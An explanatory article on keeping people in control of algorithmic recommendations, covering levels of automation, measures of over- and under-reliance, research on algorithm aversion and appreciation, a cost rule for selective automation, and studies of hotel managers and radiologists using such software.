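# Keeping human decision-makers in control of automated recommendations: why full automation is withheld, and how algorithmic outputs are presented

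## From recommendation to automatic action

An automated recommendation is an action or ranking that an algorithm proposes, and it takes effect only if a person adopts it or lets it stand. Judges receive them about bail, doctors about diagnoses, shop managers about stock, and television viewers about films. Often the software could also carry out the recommendation itself. Under full automation, it does this without a person deciding on the individual case. With a human in the loop, a person decides on each case before the output takes effect.

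### One order in five steps

A supermarket's nightly yoghurt order shows where recommendation and automatic action differ. The figures are invented, but many replenishment systems follow this kind of rule.

1. Data: the tills record sales and the stockroom records deliveries. On Tuesday evening the records show 31 cups in the store.
2. Forecast: from past sales the software expects customers to buy 40 cups before the store can next restock. A reserve of 10 brings the reorder point, the stock level below which the store should buy more, to 50.
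3. Recommended order: 31 is below 50, and the supplier sells cases of 12. One case would bring the stock to 43 and two would bring it to 55, so the software proposes two cases.
4. Authorisation: the proposal becomes the store's decision.
5. Execution: the order goes to the supplier, and the store has to pay for it.

A firm that withholds full automation lets the software run the first three steps, then stops it before one of the last two. If the software stops before authorisation, the two cases remain a proposal until the manager approves them. If it stops before execution, the order is already authorised, but the software holds it until, say, six o'clock, and the manager can change or cancel it before then. The forecast and the arithmetic are the same under either arrangement and when the software sends the order at once, so one setting in the same program can determine whether it recommends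 or acts.

A manager overrides the proposal when she rejects or changes it, and her discretion is the right to do so, whether or not she uses it. In *Ordering behavior in retail stores and implications for automated replenishment*, Van Donselaar, Gaur and colleagues (2007) studied 19,417 item-store combinations in five shops of a supermarket chain and found that managers systematically modified the automated order advice. The researchers suggest that a manager may do this because her incentives differ from the software's goal of minimising cost, or because she thinks the software orders badly.

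### Levels and functions of automation

Engineers had to describe these in-between arrangements long before shops had such software. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. A fully autonomous vehicle was beyond the technology of the time. According to *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011), Sheridan and Verplank proposed levels of automation to get some of the benefits of full autonomy without achieving it. Their table filled three pages, but later writers usually print a condensed list of ten levels, which appears here with the yoghurt order added.

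| Level | What the computer does | The yoghurt order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The manager counts the cups and writes the order |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | A screen lists every possible order size |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The screen shows three sizes |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The screen shows two cases; the manager places the order herself |
| 5 | Executes the suggestion if the person approves | The order goes out when she presses "approve" |
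| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then executes | The order goes out at six unless she cancels it |
| 7 | Executes, then always informs the person | She receives a notice of each order sent |
| 8 | Executes, and informs the person only if asked | She can look the order up |
| 9 | Executes, and informs the person only if its own rules call for it | She hears only of orders that the software flags |
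| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | She has no part in the order |

The list is useful as a vocabulary but much less reliable as a scale. Johnson and colleagues point out that the original title limited the table to "a single elemental decisive step", but later authors applied it to the whole activity of teams and machines. A supermarket, for example, can send yoghurt orders at level 7 and hold champagne orders at level 5, so it has no single level.

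The order of the levels is doubtful too. The ten descriptions in the original table were based on separate functions: requesting options, getting them, selecting an action, approving it, starting it, and telling the person what happened. These differ in kind, and Johnson and colleagues doubt that anyone can rank them. If the computer filters the options and the person has no other way to learn what they were, the filtering may settle the decision, even though getting options seems a lesser function than selecting one. A manager who can choose only among three sizes on a screen (level 3) may have less say than one who sees a single suggestion but can type in any number (level 4).

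In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) asked which functions to automate, and how far, rather than how much to automate overall. Their model has four functions, which are acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing the action. A designer can set a different level of automation for each. In the supermarket, these correspond in order to the data, the forecast, the recommended order and its execution. The model has no separate function for authorisation, which falls between selection and implementation.

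The four functions also help explain how software gets so close to acting alone. *Impacts of machine learning on work* applies them to information-processing tasks and treats analysis and selection together as matching an action to a set of input conditions. In the cup example, the input conditions are 31 cups and a forecast of 40, and the matching action is ordering two cases. Once a system can make that match, sending the order is usually trivial.

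### Approving, objecting and monitoring

For the person at the end of the process, most of the ten levels come down to what happens if she does nothing.

At level 5, an order goes out only if she approves it, so if she is ill on Tuesday, the store orders no yoghurt. At level 6, an order goes out unless she objects, so the same absence lets every order through, including the bad ones. The software and the proposals can be the same under both rules, so the default determines whether inattention leads to empty shelves or to unexamined orders.

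A right to object also requires more than the list of levels suggests. In the original wording of level 6, the computer informs the person "in plenty of time to stop it". Johnson and colleagues observe that this implies a person who follows the computer's activity as it happens and a stop function, which the table never lists. Without enough time, attention and a way to stop the computer, level 6 works like level 7. The record is also ambiguous, because an order the manager checked and let stand looks the same in the log as one that stood because she was serving a customer. Such a store has a human in the loop only if she looks at each order before six o'clock.

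When the person only monitors (level 7 and above), each order takes effect before she can intervene. She may be able to switch the system off, change its settings or correct tomorrow's order, but each individual decision is fully automated. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described the resulting jobs as having "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do".

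### Professional and consumer recommenders

Recommender systems, broadly defined, include professional systems, which advise people at work on prices, stock, bail, diagnoses or hiring, and consumer systems, which rank films, posts or products for people to watch, read or buy. Nunes and Jannach (2017), in *A Systematic Review and Taxonomy of Explanations in Decision Support*, treat both as "advice-giving systems", along with older expert systems that applied chains of rules in fields such as medicine. They also describe software as ranging from systems that support a user's decision to systems that make it, such as automated pricing algorithms.

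"Control" means something different in each family. In professional use, it means authority over an action. The manager, doctor or judge can reject the proposal or replace it with another. The consequences often fall on someone else, such as a patient or a defendant, and the professional may have to answer for them.

A viewer can ignore a recommended film, so she needs no right to override the recommendation, but she often lacks influence over what is recommended. Jugovac and Jannach (2017), in *Interacting with Recommenders*, found that users of many applications can only inspect the items shown and pick one. The system estimates their tastes from their behaviour, and they cannot correct it if it misinterprets an action or their tastes change. Control here means being able to state preferences, respond to suggestions and correct the profile the system uses. Jugovac and Jannach give the example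 of Amazon, which explained its recommendations on its site and let customers choose particular items that it should not use for later recommendations.

In terms of the five steps, the consumer still authorises what she watches or buys, but no one approves the ranking before it appears on her screen. A video service that starts the next film after a countdown goes further and puts her in the position of the manager at level 6.

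The families also differ in how easily their recommendations can be checked. A store can soon find out whether ordering two cases was about right, and a hospital can often confirm or refute a diagnosis. It is much harder to establish whether a film was the right one to suggest, because the only judge is the viewer, and she has not seen the alternatives. The rates at which people accept wrong advice and reject right advice therefore suit professional systems better, since they can be calculated only where someone can establish which recommendations were right.

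### Over-reliance and under-reliance

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, defines over-reliance as accepting a wrong recommendation and under-reliance as rejecting a correct one. It connects over-reliance with automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it, and under-reliance with algorithm aversion, the preference for a human forecast over a more accurate algorithm's.

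Suppose that a manager receives 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong.

| | She accepts | She rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation is right | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Recommendation is wrong | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 88 | 12 | 100 |

Her adherence, the share of the 100 recommendations she adopts unchanged, is 88%. She adopts 12 of the 20 wrong ones, an over-reliance of 60%, and does not adopt 4 of the 80 right ones, an under-reliance of 5%. Because the two error rates have different denominators, a manager can look sensible overall and still accept most of the wrong recommendations.

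If she corrects every wrong recommendation she rejects and replaces every right one she rejects with a wrong decision, she makes 76 + 8 = 84 right decisions. That is four more than the 80 full automation would have produced, because her rejections correct eight errors and introduce four.

If adherence stays at 88%, the number of right decisions depends on which 12 recommendations she rejects. If *x* of them were right, she accepts (80 − *x*) right recommendations and corrects (12 − *x*) wrong ones, for a total of 92 − 2*x* right decisions. That total ranges from 92, if all 12 were wrong, to 68, if all 12 were right. At *x* = 6 it is 80, the same as the software alone, so her interventions help only if more than half of the recommendations she rejects are wrong. If she picked the 12 at random, she could expect about 73 right decisions, which is worse than not intervening. These figures assume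 that she corrects every wrong recommendation she rejects. If she sometimes replaces one wrong order with another, a larger share of her rejections must be of wrong recommendations for her to match the software.

*An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of a system that is right in 66.7% of cases and whose users follow it in 66.7% of cases. Their decisions could be right anywhere from 33.3% to 100% of the time.

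Adherence is nevertheless an attractive measure because it can be calculated from any order log. RELEX Solutions, a vendor of replenishment software, suggests that firms wanting more efficient replenishment track the proportion of order proposals approved. This is a reasonable measure of labour saved, but it doesn't measure whether the orders were good, since a manager who approves everything unread scores 100%. Eight of the 22 experiments in the review reported such an agreement rate, and Raees and Papangelis conclude that it does not measure whether the reliance was appropriate.

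Adherence has a further defect: it counts the cases in which the recommendation changed nothing. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) therefore defines reliance only over cases in which the human's own recommendation differs from the AI's. The reliance level is the probability that the decision-maker then chooses the AI's:

γ = Pr(final choice = AI's recommendation | AI's recommendation ≠ human's recommendation)

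Suppose the manager would have written the same order as the software in 70 of the 100 cases, and accepted the software's order in all 70. She followed the software in 18 of the 30 cases where they disagreed, so her reliance level is 60%, although her adherence is still 88%.

To calculate this, a researcher has to know what the person would have done unaided. In 20 of the 22 experiments in the review, participants first decided alone, then saw the advice and could revise their answer. Researchers can therefore distinguish participants who dropped a wrong answer for correct advice from those who were right all along, and can see who kept a right answer despite wrong advice. However, the experiments differ from real work, since 20 of the 22 relied on novices, often on tasks outside their expertise. Field data such as order logs show real managers handling real stock, but they seldom record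 what the managers would have ordered without seeing the proposal.

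## Why people refuse automation that would work

Order logs seldom record why a manager changed a proposal, let alone why her firm never let the software send orders by itself. Researchers usually discuss such reluctance as algorithm aversion, but the term covers only part of it. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2025) includes both the preference for a less accurate human and "softer" forms, in which people prefer a human without clear evidence about who does better. A shop manager who cuts the yoghurt order because the school next door is closed tomorrow fits neither description. Someone who wants a judge to decide on bail may accept that a program predicts better and still object to letting it decide.

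In *A Systematic Review of Algorithm Aversion in Augmented Decision Making*, Burton, Stein and Jensen (2020) reviewed 61 peer-reviewed articles from 1950 to 2018. They sorted the proposed causes of algorithm aversion, and the remedies for it, into five themes: expectations and expertise, decision autonomy, incentivisation, cognitive compatibility, and divergent rationalities. They add that the themes seem to depend on one another, which makes people's own explanations hard to interpret. A doctor who says she doesn't trust a diagnostic program may doubt its record, want to decide for herself, or fear a patient's complaint.

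### Knowledge the software lacks

*Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations* (Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner, 2023) studies nine hotels whose managers received price recommendations from an outside firm. The data cover about 14 months, with almost six million daily price observations and some 60,000 bookings. The firm's algorithm uses bookings, weather, local events, public holidays, the hotel's reputation and competitors' prices. In the paper's example, a manager knows when her chef is on leave, information the algorithm probably lacks. She can accept recommendations with one click, or open another screen and type in her own prices.

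Software could have carried out these decisions. Some suppliers of pricing software already change prices automatically within an agreed range and ask for approval only for changes outside it. The nine hotels left every price to a manager, although pricing took up only a small part of her week.

The managers made little use of this authority. On average, they changed the price for a given room and arrival date once every 35 days, while the recommendation changed every seven days. When they changed a price, they copied the recommendation exactly about 84% of the time. Garcia and colleagues estimate that managers could draw on very precise information of their own but rarely did so.

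The researchers then simulated full automation. Compared with never changing prices, the managers reduced the expected loss from mispricing by 1 to 2 percent. The algorithm alone would have reduced it by 4 to 36 percent, depending on the hotel, even though it would have ignored what only the manager knew. About 80% of the gain would have come from changing prices more often. These estimates come from a fitted economic model, and automating the decisions in practice could turn out differently.

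Older comparisons of people and formulas also favour the formulas. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) cites an analysis of 136 studies on human health and behaviour in which algorithms outperformed human forecasters by 10% on average. But this average doesn't settle what a manager should do on the day the chef is away. She seems to have a good reason to override the software when she can name a fact that it doesn't receive. General experience is a weaker reason, because a formula may already use the same signs and weigh them more consistently. Even when she can name such a fact, she doesn't have to approve every price. She could pass the fact on to the supplier, and these managers already exchanged information about local demand with theirs.

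### An adviser with different aims

A manager has better reason to refuse automation if the software is designed to achieve something she does not want. This may be why the supermarket managers changed the orders the software recommended.

The hotels are a subtler case, because both sides wanted the hotels to earn more. The firm charged a fixed fee and advertised its clients' revenue gains, so it did well when the hotels did. The conflict arose because changing a price takes a manager time and thought but takes the algorithm almost no effort, so the algorithm's designer would like more frequent changes than the manager finds worthwhile.

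Garcia and colleagues model one pricing decision as follows. The best price change, *p*\*, is the sum of three pieces of information:

*p*\* = *x* + *y* + *z*

The algorithm has access to *x*. The manager learns *y*, which comes to mind as soon as she thinks about the room, and can work out *z* if she thinks harder. If the price changes by *p*, the hotel loses η(*p* − *p*\*)² in profit, where *p*\* is the most profitable price change and η is a constant.

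1. The manager sees the current price and the recommended change, *r*, and decides whether to give the room any attention. If she doesn't, the price stays as it is.
2. If she does, she pays an attention cost and learns *y*.
3. She then either copies *r* or pays a further thinking cost, learns *z* and sets whatever price she likes.

The designer exaggerates the recommendation to get the decision-maker past the first step. The recommendation is *r* = *bx*, and the researchers estimate that *b* is 1.2 for the whole sample and between 1.05 and 1.5 for individual hotels.

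Suppose *x* is 10% and *y* and *z* are zero. The algorithm recommends 12%. Copying it leaves the price two points too high, while ignoring it leaves the price ten points too low. Because losses grow with the square of the error, copying costs the hotel only 4% as much as ignoring it (2² against 10²). A busy manager can therefore be right to copy a figure she knows is inflated.

In the model, managers know about the exaggeration, so on average it does not deceive them. The designer still cannot stop exaggerating, because a manager who expects exaggeration would read an honest 10% as 8.3% and be less likely to bother with it.

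The price data fit this account. When managers set a price by hand, it moved on average by only 0.72% for each 1% change in the recommendation. That figure alone would imply a *b* of about 1.39 (1 ÷ 0.72). The researchers' estimate is lower because managers tend to set prices by hand when their own information contradicts the recommendation, which lowers this average response.

This is a weak argument for keeping the manager. The designer exaggerates only to prod the manager, so full automation would remove the motive, and in the simulation unbiased prices account for about 10% of the gain from automation. The argument is stronger if the designer's aims really differ from the manager's. Garcia and colleagues mention that guests may react badly to changing prices, in which case a manager who leaves prices alone could be maximising profit. A supplier that earns a commission on each booking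 might also prefer full rooms to profitable ones, and automation would let it set prices accordingly, with no manager to stop it.

### Loss of trust after an error

A manager may stop using software after a week of bad results, even without any special knowledge or any objection to what it is meant to achieve. Dietvorst and colleagues tested this in five experiments with 2,367 participants.

In the first study, participants in a university laboratory played admissions officers. They used application data, such as test scores and work experience, to forecast the success of real MBA students, as a percentile of their class. A statistical model made forecasts for the same students from the same data. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four kinds of preparation: seeing 15 of the model's forecasts with the true results, making 15 forecasts themselves and seeing the true results,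 doing both, or doing neither.

All participants then chose whether to use their own forecasts or the model's for all ten of the next students. They received a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the student's actual percentile. The other experiments varied the task, the payment or the human forecaster.

| Experiment | Participants | Forecast | Alternative to the model | Model's average error | Human's average error |
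|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 361 | MBA students' success | Own forecasts | 22.1 percentiles | 26.6 percentiles |
| 2 | 206 | MBA students' success | Own forecasts | 22.6 percentiles | 28.6 percentiles |
| 3a | 410 | US states ranked by airline passengers | Own forecast | 4.5 ranks | 8.9 ranks |
| 3b | 1,036 | US states ranked by airline passengers | Own forecast | 4.3 ranks | 8.3 ranks |
| 4 | 354 | MBA students' success | Another participant's forecasts | 22.0 percentiles | 26.6 percentiles |

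Participants would have earned more by betting on the model in every experiment. Yet in all four experiments that varied what participants saw, those who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it. Seeing the human's results did not make them significantly less likely to do so. Of the 741 people who saw both, 83% had watched the model do better, and this group was still among the least likely to choose it. Among participants in experiment 3b who thought the model was likelier than they were to get a state exactly right, 63% of those who had not seen it perform chose it, compared with 55% of those who had, a real but modest difference.

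Some of the lost confidence was justified, because people had expected far too much. In experiment 3b, participants with no feedback thought the model would rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right and that they would get about 17 right themselves. In fact, the model got 6 right and participants got 2. Those who saw their own results also roughly halved their estimate of themselves, but they did not switch to the model, and this uneven reaction still needs explaining.

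One possible reason people refuse automation is that they expect humans to improve. Participants rated humans as better than the model at learning from mistakes and getting better with practice. If they were right, a person would be less likely than the model to repeat an error.

The model in these experiments also stayed the same, so participants could gain nothing from caution. In a working store, three bad orders in a row may mean that someone entered a delivery wrongly, and it is sensible for a manager to stop trusting the software until she has checked. The experiments show that people can abandon a better forecaster after ordinary errors, but they can't establish how often a manager is wrong to do so.

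*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), by the same three researchers, proposes reducing algorithm aversion by letting people adjust the forecasts slightly. It also cites a survey of 240 firms, many of which did not use a forecasting algorithm. Those that did made fewer forecasting errors, though they may also have differed in other ways.

### When people prefer the algorithm

Four years later a second group of experiments seemed to find the opposite. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked people for an estimate, gave them advice and let them revise. Everyone in an experiment received the same advice, but some read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. The researchers measured the weight that each person gave it:

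weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first guesses 150 pounds, receives the advice 163 and settles on 156.5 gives the advice a weight of 50%. The weight is 0% if they ignore the advice and 100% if they adopt it fully.

Logg and colleagues had 202 people guess a man's weight from a photograph, then revise their guesses after seeing advice. On average, people moved their guesses 45% of the way towards the advice when it was labelled as an algorithm's, and 30% when the same advice was labelled as other people's. The figures were 37% and 21% for forecasts of songs' chart positions, and 38% and 26% for predictions of how attractive one stranger would find another. When Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment, the researchers on average expected people to rely more on the human advice.

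The two papers contradict each other much less than their titles suggest. None of Logg's participants had seen the algorithm make a mistake. Dietvorst's participants who had not seen the model perform also preferred it to a human, or were indifferent. Which finding applies to a workplace therefore depends partly on how soon people there see the algorithm's errors. A store manager sees an empty yoghurt shelf within days, while an analyst forecasting a conflict between states may wait years to learn whether the forecast was wrong.

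People are also less willing to rely on an algorithm when it replaces their own judgement than when it replaces someone else's. When Logg and colleagues repeated Dietvorst's airline task without feedback, 88% of participants bet on the algorithm over another participant's estimate, but 66% bet on it over their own. Self-confidence explains part of what looks like distrust of machines, and it may also explain part of what Burton and colleagues call decision autonomy.

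The studies also used different measures. A person who moves 40% of the way towards some advice has treated it as a recommendation, whereas Dietvorst's participants had to hand over all their official forecasts or none, which is closer to full automation. Someone can consistently welcome advice and refuse to hand over the decision. This difference can't be the whole explanation, because most of Logg's participants also accepted a handover when they had no record of errors to look at.

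Even people who relied more on an algorithm than on another person gave the algorithm too little weight. In a further experiment with 671 people, Logg and colleagues explained that the algorithm drew on 314 people's estimates, while the human advice came from one person picked at random. The researchers reckoned that participants should have given the algorithm's advice a weight of 100%. Participants gave it 34%, compared with 24% for the single person's advice.

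Experts relied less on algorithmic advice than the public did in a study by Logg and colleagues, which compared 70 US national security professionals with 301 members of the public on a weight estimate and three forecasts about business and world events. The professionals heavily discounted all advice, whether it was labelled human or algorithmic. On the three forecasts, they were about as accurate as the public when the advice was labelled human, but less accurate when it was labelled algorithmic, because the public followed it and they did not. This is only mild evidence against appealing to expertise in general as a reason to reject algorithmic advice. There were only three forecasts, and one piece of advice was so wrong that ignoring it was reasonable in hindsight: it gave a 12% chance that a government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack, and the government did.

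### Someone has to answer for the result

A patient harmed by a wrong diagnosis can demand an explanation from a doctor, complain about her and perhaps see her disciplined, but none of this works on a program. People affected by a decision may therefore want a person to make it, even if they expect that person to make more mistakes than the program would.

There is some evidence that people refuse automation that would work. Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) cite experiments in which people preferred not to use algorithms for medical decisions, and preferred doctors who did not consult them. Sunstein and Gaffe warn that federal agencies that use algorithms might face serious public resistance. *The future of artificial intelligence at work* reviews how people react when automated decisions concern them or others, and notes that earlier research generally concentrated on the decision-maker instead.

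Such attitudes give professionals their own reason to refuse automation. If patients think less of a doctor who consults a program, it is rational for her to protect her standing by ignoring it, even when it would improve her diagnoses. Her patients may be worse off as a result.

It is unclear how deeply the public objects to automated decisions. AIhub's *Benefits and control influence the acceptance of automated decision making* (2023) reports on a study at Radboud University by Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen. People often say they find algorithms scary, but in concrete situations the participants dropped their objections and looked mainly at what they stood to gain. Patients and bail defendants may be harder to persuade because they have more to lose.

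A person can also sign off on a decision without really making it. The hotel managers were accountable for prices that they had mostly copied. If a doctor approves every output without reading it, the hospital has someone to blame, but nobody has considered the patient's case. The need for an accountable person justifies withholding automation only if that person has the time and information to decide differently.

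### Costly and irreversible mistakes

The more harm a wrong action would do, the less the software's overall error rate helps people decide whether to let it act. A shop that orders too much yoghurt can sell the surplus at a discount, but an amputation is permanent.

Suppose software makes four mistakes in 100 cases, at an average cost of €1,000, and a person makes six, at an average cost of €500. The software is more accurate, but its mistakes cost €4,000 in total, compared with €3,000 for the person's. A firm would be right to keep the person if it had good evidence about the costs. This may partly explain why managers disagree with the people who built their software, if the managers look at the cost of errors and the builders look at the number.

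People can easily misjudge those costs. In Dietvorst's experiment 3b, participants who had seen the model perform thought it was more likely to make a "really bad estimate" than those who had not (about 4.4 against 3.8 on a nine-point scale). But the model's average error was about half the participants', and its errors varied only about half as much, so there was little reason to fear a rare disaster in that task.

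High stakes can also be a reason to use the software. If a program makes fewer serious diagnostic errors than a doctor, refusing it does the most harm when the illness is most serious.

When the recommendation had changed by more than 10%, hotel managers who updated a price copied the recommendation 95% of the time, more often than for small changes. This is not what we would expect if they were being cautious. In Garcia and colleagues' model, it happens because a large change gets the attention of managers who are too busy to work out a price themselves. Irreversibility is also a poor reason to insist on approving each change for room prices, since they are easy to correct the next day.

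### Skill, status and jobs

Some people would refuse even a system that made no mistakes, because they want to keep the work. In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) asked about a similar case. Between January and May 2025, the Stanford researchers surveyed 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations about 844 computer tasks. Workers rated how much they would want an AI system to do a task for them if it could do the task completely, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("entirely"). Before answering, they considered how much they enjoyed the task and whether they feared for their jobs.

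The average rating was above the midpoint for 46.1% of the tasks. Only about 7% of tasks averaged 4 or more, and only about 6% averaged 2 or less. Among people who gave a rating of at least 3, the most common reason for wanting automation was to free time for more valuable work, which appeared in 69% of responses.

In recorded interviews about how they imagined using AI in their daily work, 28% of participants expressed fears or other negative feelings. Of these, 45% (about 13% of all participants) did not trust AI to be accurate, capable or reliable, 23% (about 6% of all participants) feared for their jobs, and 16.3% (about 5% of all participants) felt it lacked human qualities. People in this last group also spoke of losing creative control and wanting to keep a say in decisions.

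Fear of job loss therefore seems a less common motive than one might expect. However, the interview question did not ask about it directly, and the workers were recruited online and may worry less about software than others do. Distrust, which better software might remove, was twice as common.

The survey also asked how much collaboration between worker and AI each task would need to be done effectively, on a scale from none to continuous human involvement. In 45.2% of occupations, the most common answer was the middle level, an equal partnership. Shao and colleagues treat this as the level workers desire, and they expect friction as AI improves because workers generally preferred more human involvement. But since the question asked about need, the answers mix what workers want with what they thought AI could do in early 2025.

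Fifty-two AI experts rated what AI could do at the time. Combining their ratings with the workers' gives a "red light" zone of tasks that AI could do but workers would rather keep, and a "low priority" zone of tasks where both AI's capability and workers' desire for automation are low. The researchers matched companies backed by the start-up investor Y Combinator to the tasks, and 41% of the matches fell in these two zones. The experts' ratings are probably more out of date than the workers', because AI has improved a great deal since then and the workers were already imagining a system that could do the whole task.

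Customers, however, gain nothing from a manager's attachment to her work if software would stock the shop better. Her attachment is still a real interest that a firm can reasonably give weight to, but calling it a concern for quality makes it harder to judge.

### Which reasons survive better software

Four of the reasons people refuse automation are private knowledge, conflicting aims, distrust after errors and fear of serious mistakes. All four depend on the prediction that a person will decide better than the software, so they would no longer apply if the software decided better in every case, by the standards of the people affected. Each prediction can be right at one firm and wrong at another, and a firm can test it by recording overrides and their results.

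People would still want someone to answer for the result, and they would still want to keep their work. The mechanisms that Sunstein and Gaffe list divide in the same way. The belief that certain experts have unique knowledge is a claim about accuracy, but a desire for agency and a moral reaction against judgement by algorithms are not, so more test results will not resolve objections based on them.

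A manager may value her skill at ordering for its own sake, but the store also needs someone who can recognise a bad order when the data are wrong. If she loses that ability through lack of practice, automation that worked well at first may become less safe.

Keeping a person in charge for reasons of legitimacy still leads to some worse decisions, which often harm someone other than the decision-maker. If the invented manager rejects 12 of her 100 recommendations at random, having her answer for the orders means about seven fewer good ones. Few shops would accept that loss for yoghurt. A court might accept it for bail, but the seven would then include people it wrongly held or released.

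## Choosing which cases the machine may decide alone

Under selective automation, a firm lets software decide some cases alone and refer the rest to a person. The supermarket that sends yoghurt orders automatically but holds champagne orders for review does this crudely, by product. It could also send routine champagne orders automatically and hold only those for which the software's recommendation is less certain.

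### When a review pays for itself

Whether to hold an order depends on six quantities, shown here with invented values.

| Symbol | Meaning | Champagne order |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | Chance that the recommendation is right | Varies by order |
| *L* | Loss from a wrong automatic action | €400 |
| *c* | Cost of a review | €6 |
| *d* | Chance that the reviewer catches an error | 0.6 |
| *f* | Chance that the reviewer rejects a right recommendation | 0.05 |
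| *m* | Cost of rejecting a right recommendation | €40 |

If the software acts alone, the expected loss is (1 − *p*)*L*. If the manager reviews the order, the store bears three costs instead:

1. It pays *c* for her time, whatever she decides.
2. She misses some errors, at an expected cost of (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*L*.
3. She rejects some right recommendations, at an expected cost of *pfm*.

Review pays when these add up to less than (1 − *p*)*L*. Subtracting the cost of the missed errors from both sides leaves:

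(1 − *p*)*dL* > *c* + *pfm*

The left side is the expected loss she prevents, assuming that catching an error avoids the whole loss, and the right side is the cost of her review. At *p* = 0.95 she prevents an expected loss of €12 at a cost of €7.90, so the store should hold the order. At *p* = 0.99 the expected loss she prevents falls to €2.40 and her review costs about €8, so the software should send the order. The two sides are equal at *p* = (*dL* − *c*) ÷ (*dL* + *fm*), which is 234 ÷ 242, or about 0.967.

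Suppose the store places 1,000 champagne orders a year, 800 with *p* = 0.99 and 200 with *p* = 0.90. Reviewing only the 200 saves about €3,240 compared with full automation. Reviewing all 1,000 costs about €1,220 more than full automation, because checking the other 800 costs more than reviewing the 200 saves.

The result depends heavily on how many errors the reviewer catches. If she catches only 20% (*d* = 0.2), a review at *p* = 0.95 prevents €4 of losses and still costs €7.90, so it no longer pays. The break-even point falls to about 0.90. If the store followed the rule strictly, it would then automate even orders that are wrong almost one time in ten. But the rule compares only this reviewer with no reviewer, and the store might do better to give her more time or find someone who knows champagne.

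### What the rule leaves out

In practice, *p* usually comes from the software's own confidence score. The score helps only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 99% of the orders scored at 99% turn out right. If only 95% do, the store will send orders it should have held, and it may not notice for some time because nobody looks at those orders before they go out.

The loss *L* is an average, which can hide a rare, very expensive error. If 999 wrong orders in 1,000 cost €300 each and one costs €100,000, the average is about €400, but a store that has never had the €100,000 error will estimate €300. A high confidence score doesn't make such an order safe. A simple precaution is to refer every order above a certain size to a person, whatever its score.

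The firm also chooses whose losses to count. If a court's software is less accurate for one group of defendants but scores them as confidently as everyone else, that group will suffer more of the errors in cases no judge reviews. If the confidence scores reflect the lower accuracy, the same group will have to wait for a judge more often. Neither outcome is obviously fair, even if it has the lower total loss.

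The rule also gives no value to having a person answer for the decision. A court could account for this by setting a fixed limit, such as letting software release defendants automatically but never detain them. The rule would then apply only to releases.

### Learning to defer

A case that is hard for the software may be just as hard for the person who receives it. A method called learning to defer addresses this by training a model on past cases to predict when a person will do better than the software. The training data must include the software's answer, the person's answer and the right answer for each case.

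Suppose that a wrong decision costs €400 and having a person decide a case costs €6. On one case, the software has a 70% chance of being right and the person 65%. On another, the chances are 90% and 97%. A system that refers the cases it is least sure about to a person would refer the first, which makes the expected result €26 worse. Referring the second would make the expected result €22 better, even though the software is fairly confident about that case.

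Designers can train the software and the referral rule together, as Mozannar and Sontag proposed in 2020. Training can then focus on the cases the software will decide, even if the software does badly on those it will hand over to a person.

The method predicts people's decisions from past records, but people may decide differently when only some cases are referred to them. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, point out that earlier work ignores how people adjust their beliefs and effort to the set of cases they receive. A doctor who knows that the software has removed the easy scans may reasonably suspect disease more often, or look harder.

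### Radiologists beside the machine

Seeing the software's answer can also change a reviewer's performance. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* with 227 professional radiologists, who read chest X-rays of past patients and estimated the chance that each showed a given abnormality. Along with the X-ray, the radiologists saw the patient's clinical history, a neural network's estimate, both or neither. The network had only the X-ray. The researchers used the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists as the right answer.

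The network was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its estimates led the radiologists to adjust their own, closing the average gap by about 18%, but did not make them significantly more accurate on average. Clinical history reduced their error by 4%, so they had useful information that the network lacked.

The average combines gains and losses. Radiologists improved when the network gave a low probability of an abnormality and got worse when it gave an intermediate one. A radiologist who weighed the evidence correctly would not expect to do worse with an extra estimate, since she could ignore it.

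Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how the radiologists combined the network's estimates with their own, and found two mistakes. The radiologists gave the network's evidence about a quarter of its full weight (0.26) and their own evidence nearly full weight (0.87). They also treated the two estimates as independent, although both came largely from the same image, so they partly counted the same evidence twice. When the network's estimated chance of an abnormality was between 20% and 60%, radiologists who saw it raised their own estimates on average, although a correct calculation would have lowered them.

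*Does AI Crowd Out Context?* reports that, without AI, clinical history helped radiologists most in the cases where it was most valuable. When they saw AI predictions beside the history, this pattern reversed. This is a further problem if a person is kept in the process because she knows things the software does not.

Agarwal and colleagues then calculated whether the network, a radiologist, or a radiologist who sees the network's estimate should decide each case. They priced a radiologist's time at $10 a case and varied the cost of a missed diagnosis. For airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung, the network should decide almost every case if a miss costs less than $100. When a miss is costly enough, a radiologist should take part in about half the cases, mostly without seeing the network's estimate. If radiologists correctly combined the estimate with their own reading, far more cases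 would go to a radiologist who sees it.

This is good evidence that assistance can fail to help, but weaker evidence for the proposed division of work, which the researchers calculated but did not test. They also considered one abnormality at a time, and a radiologist who still has to search the same X-ray for others may save little time when the network rules out opacity.

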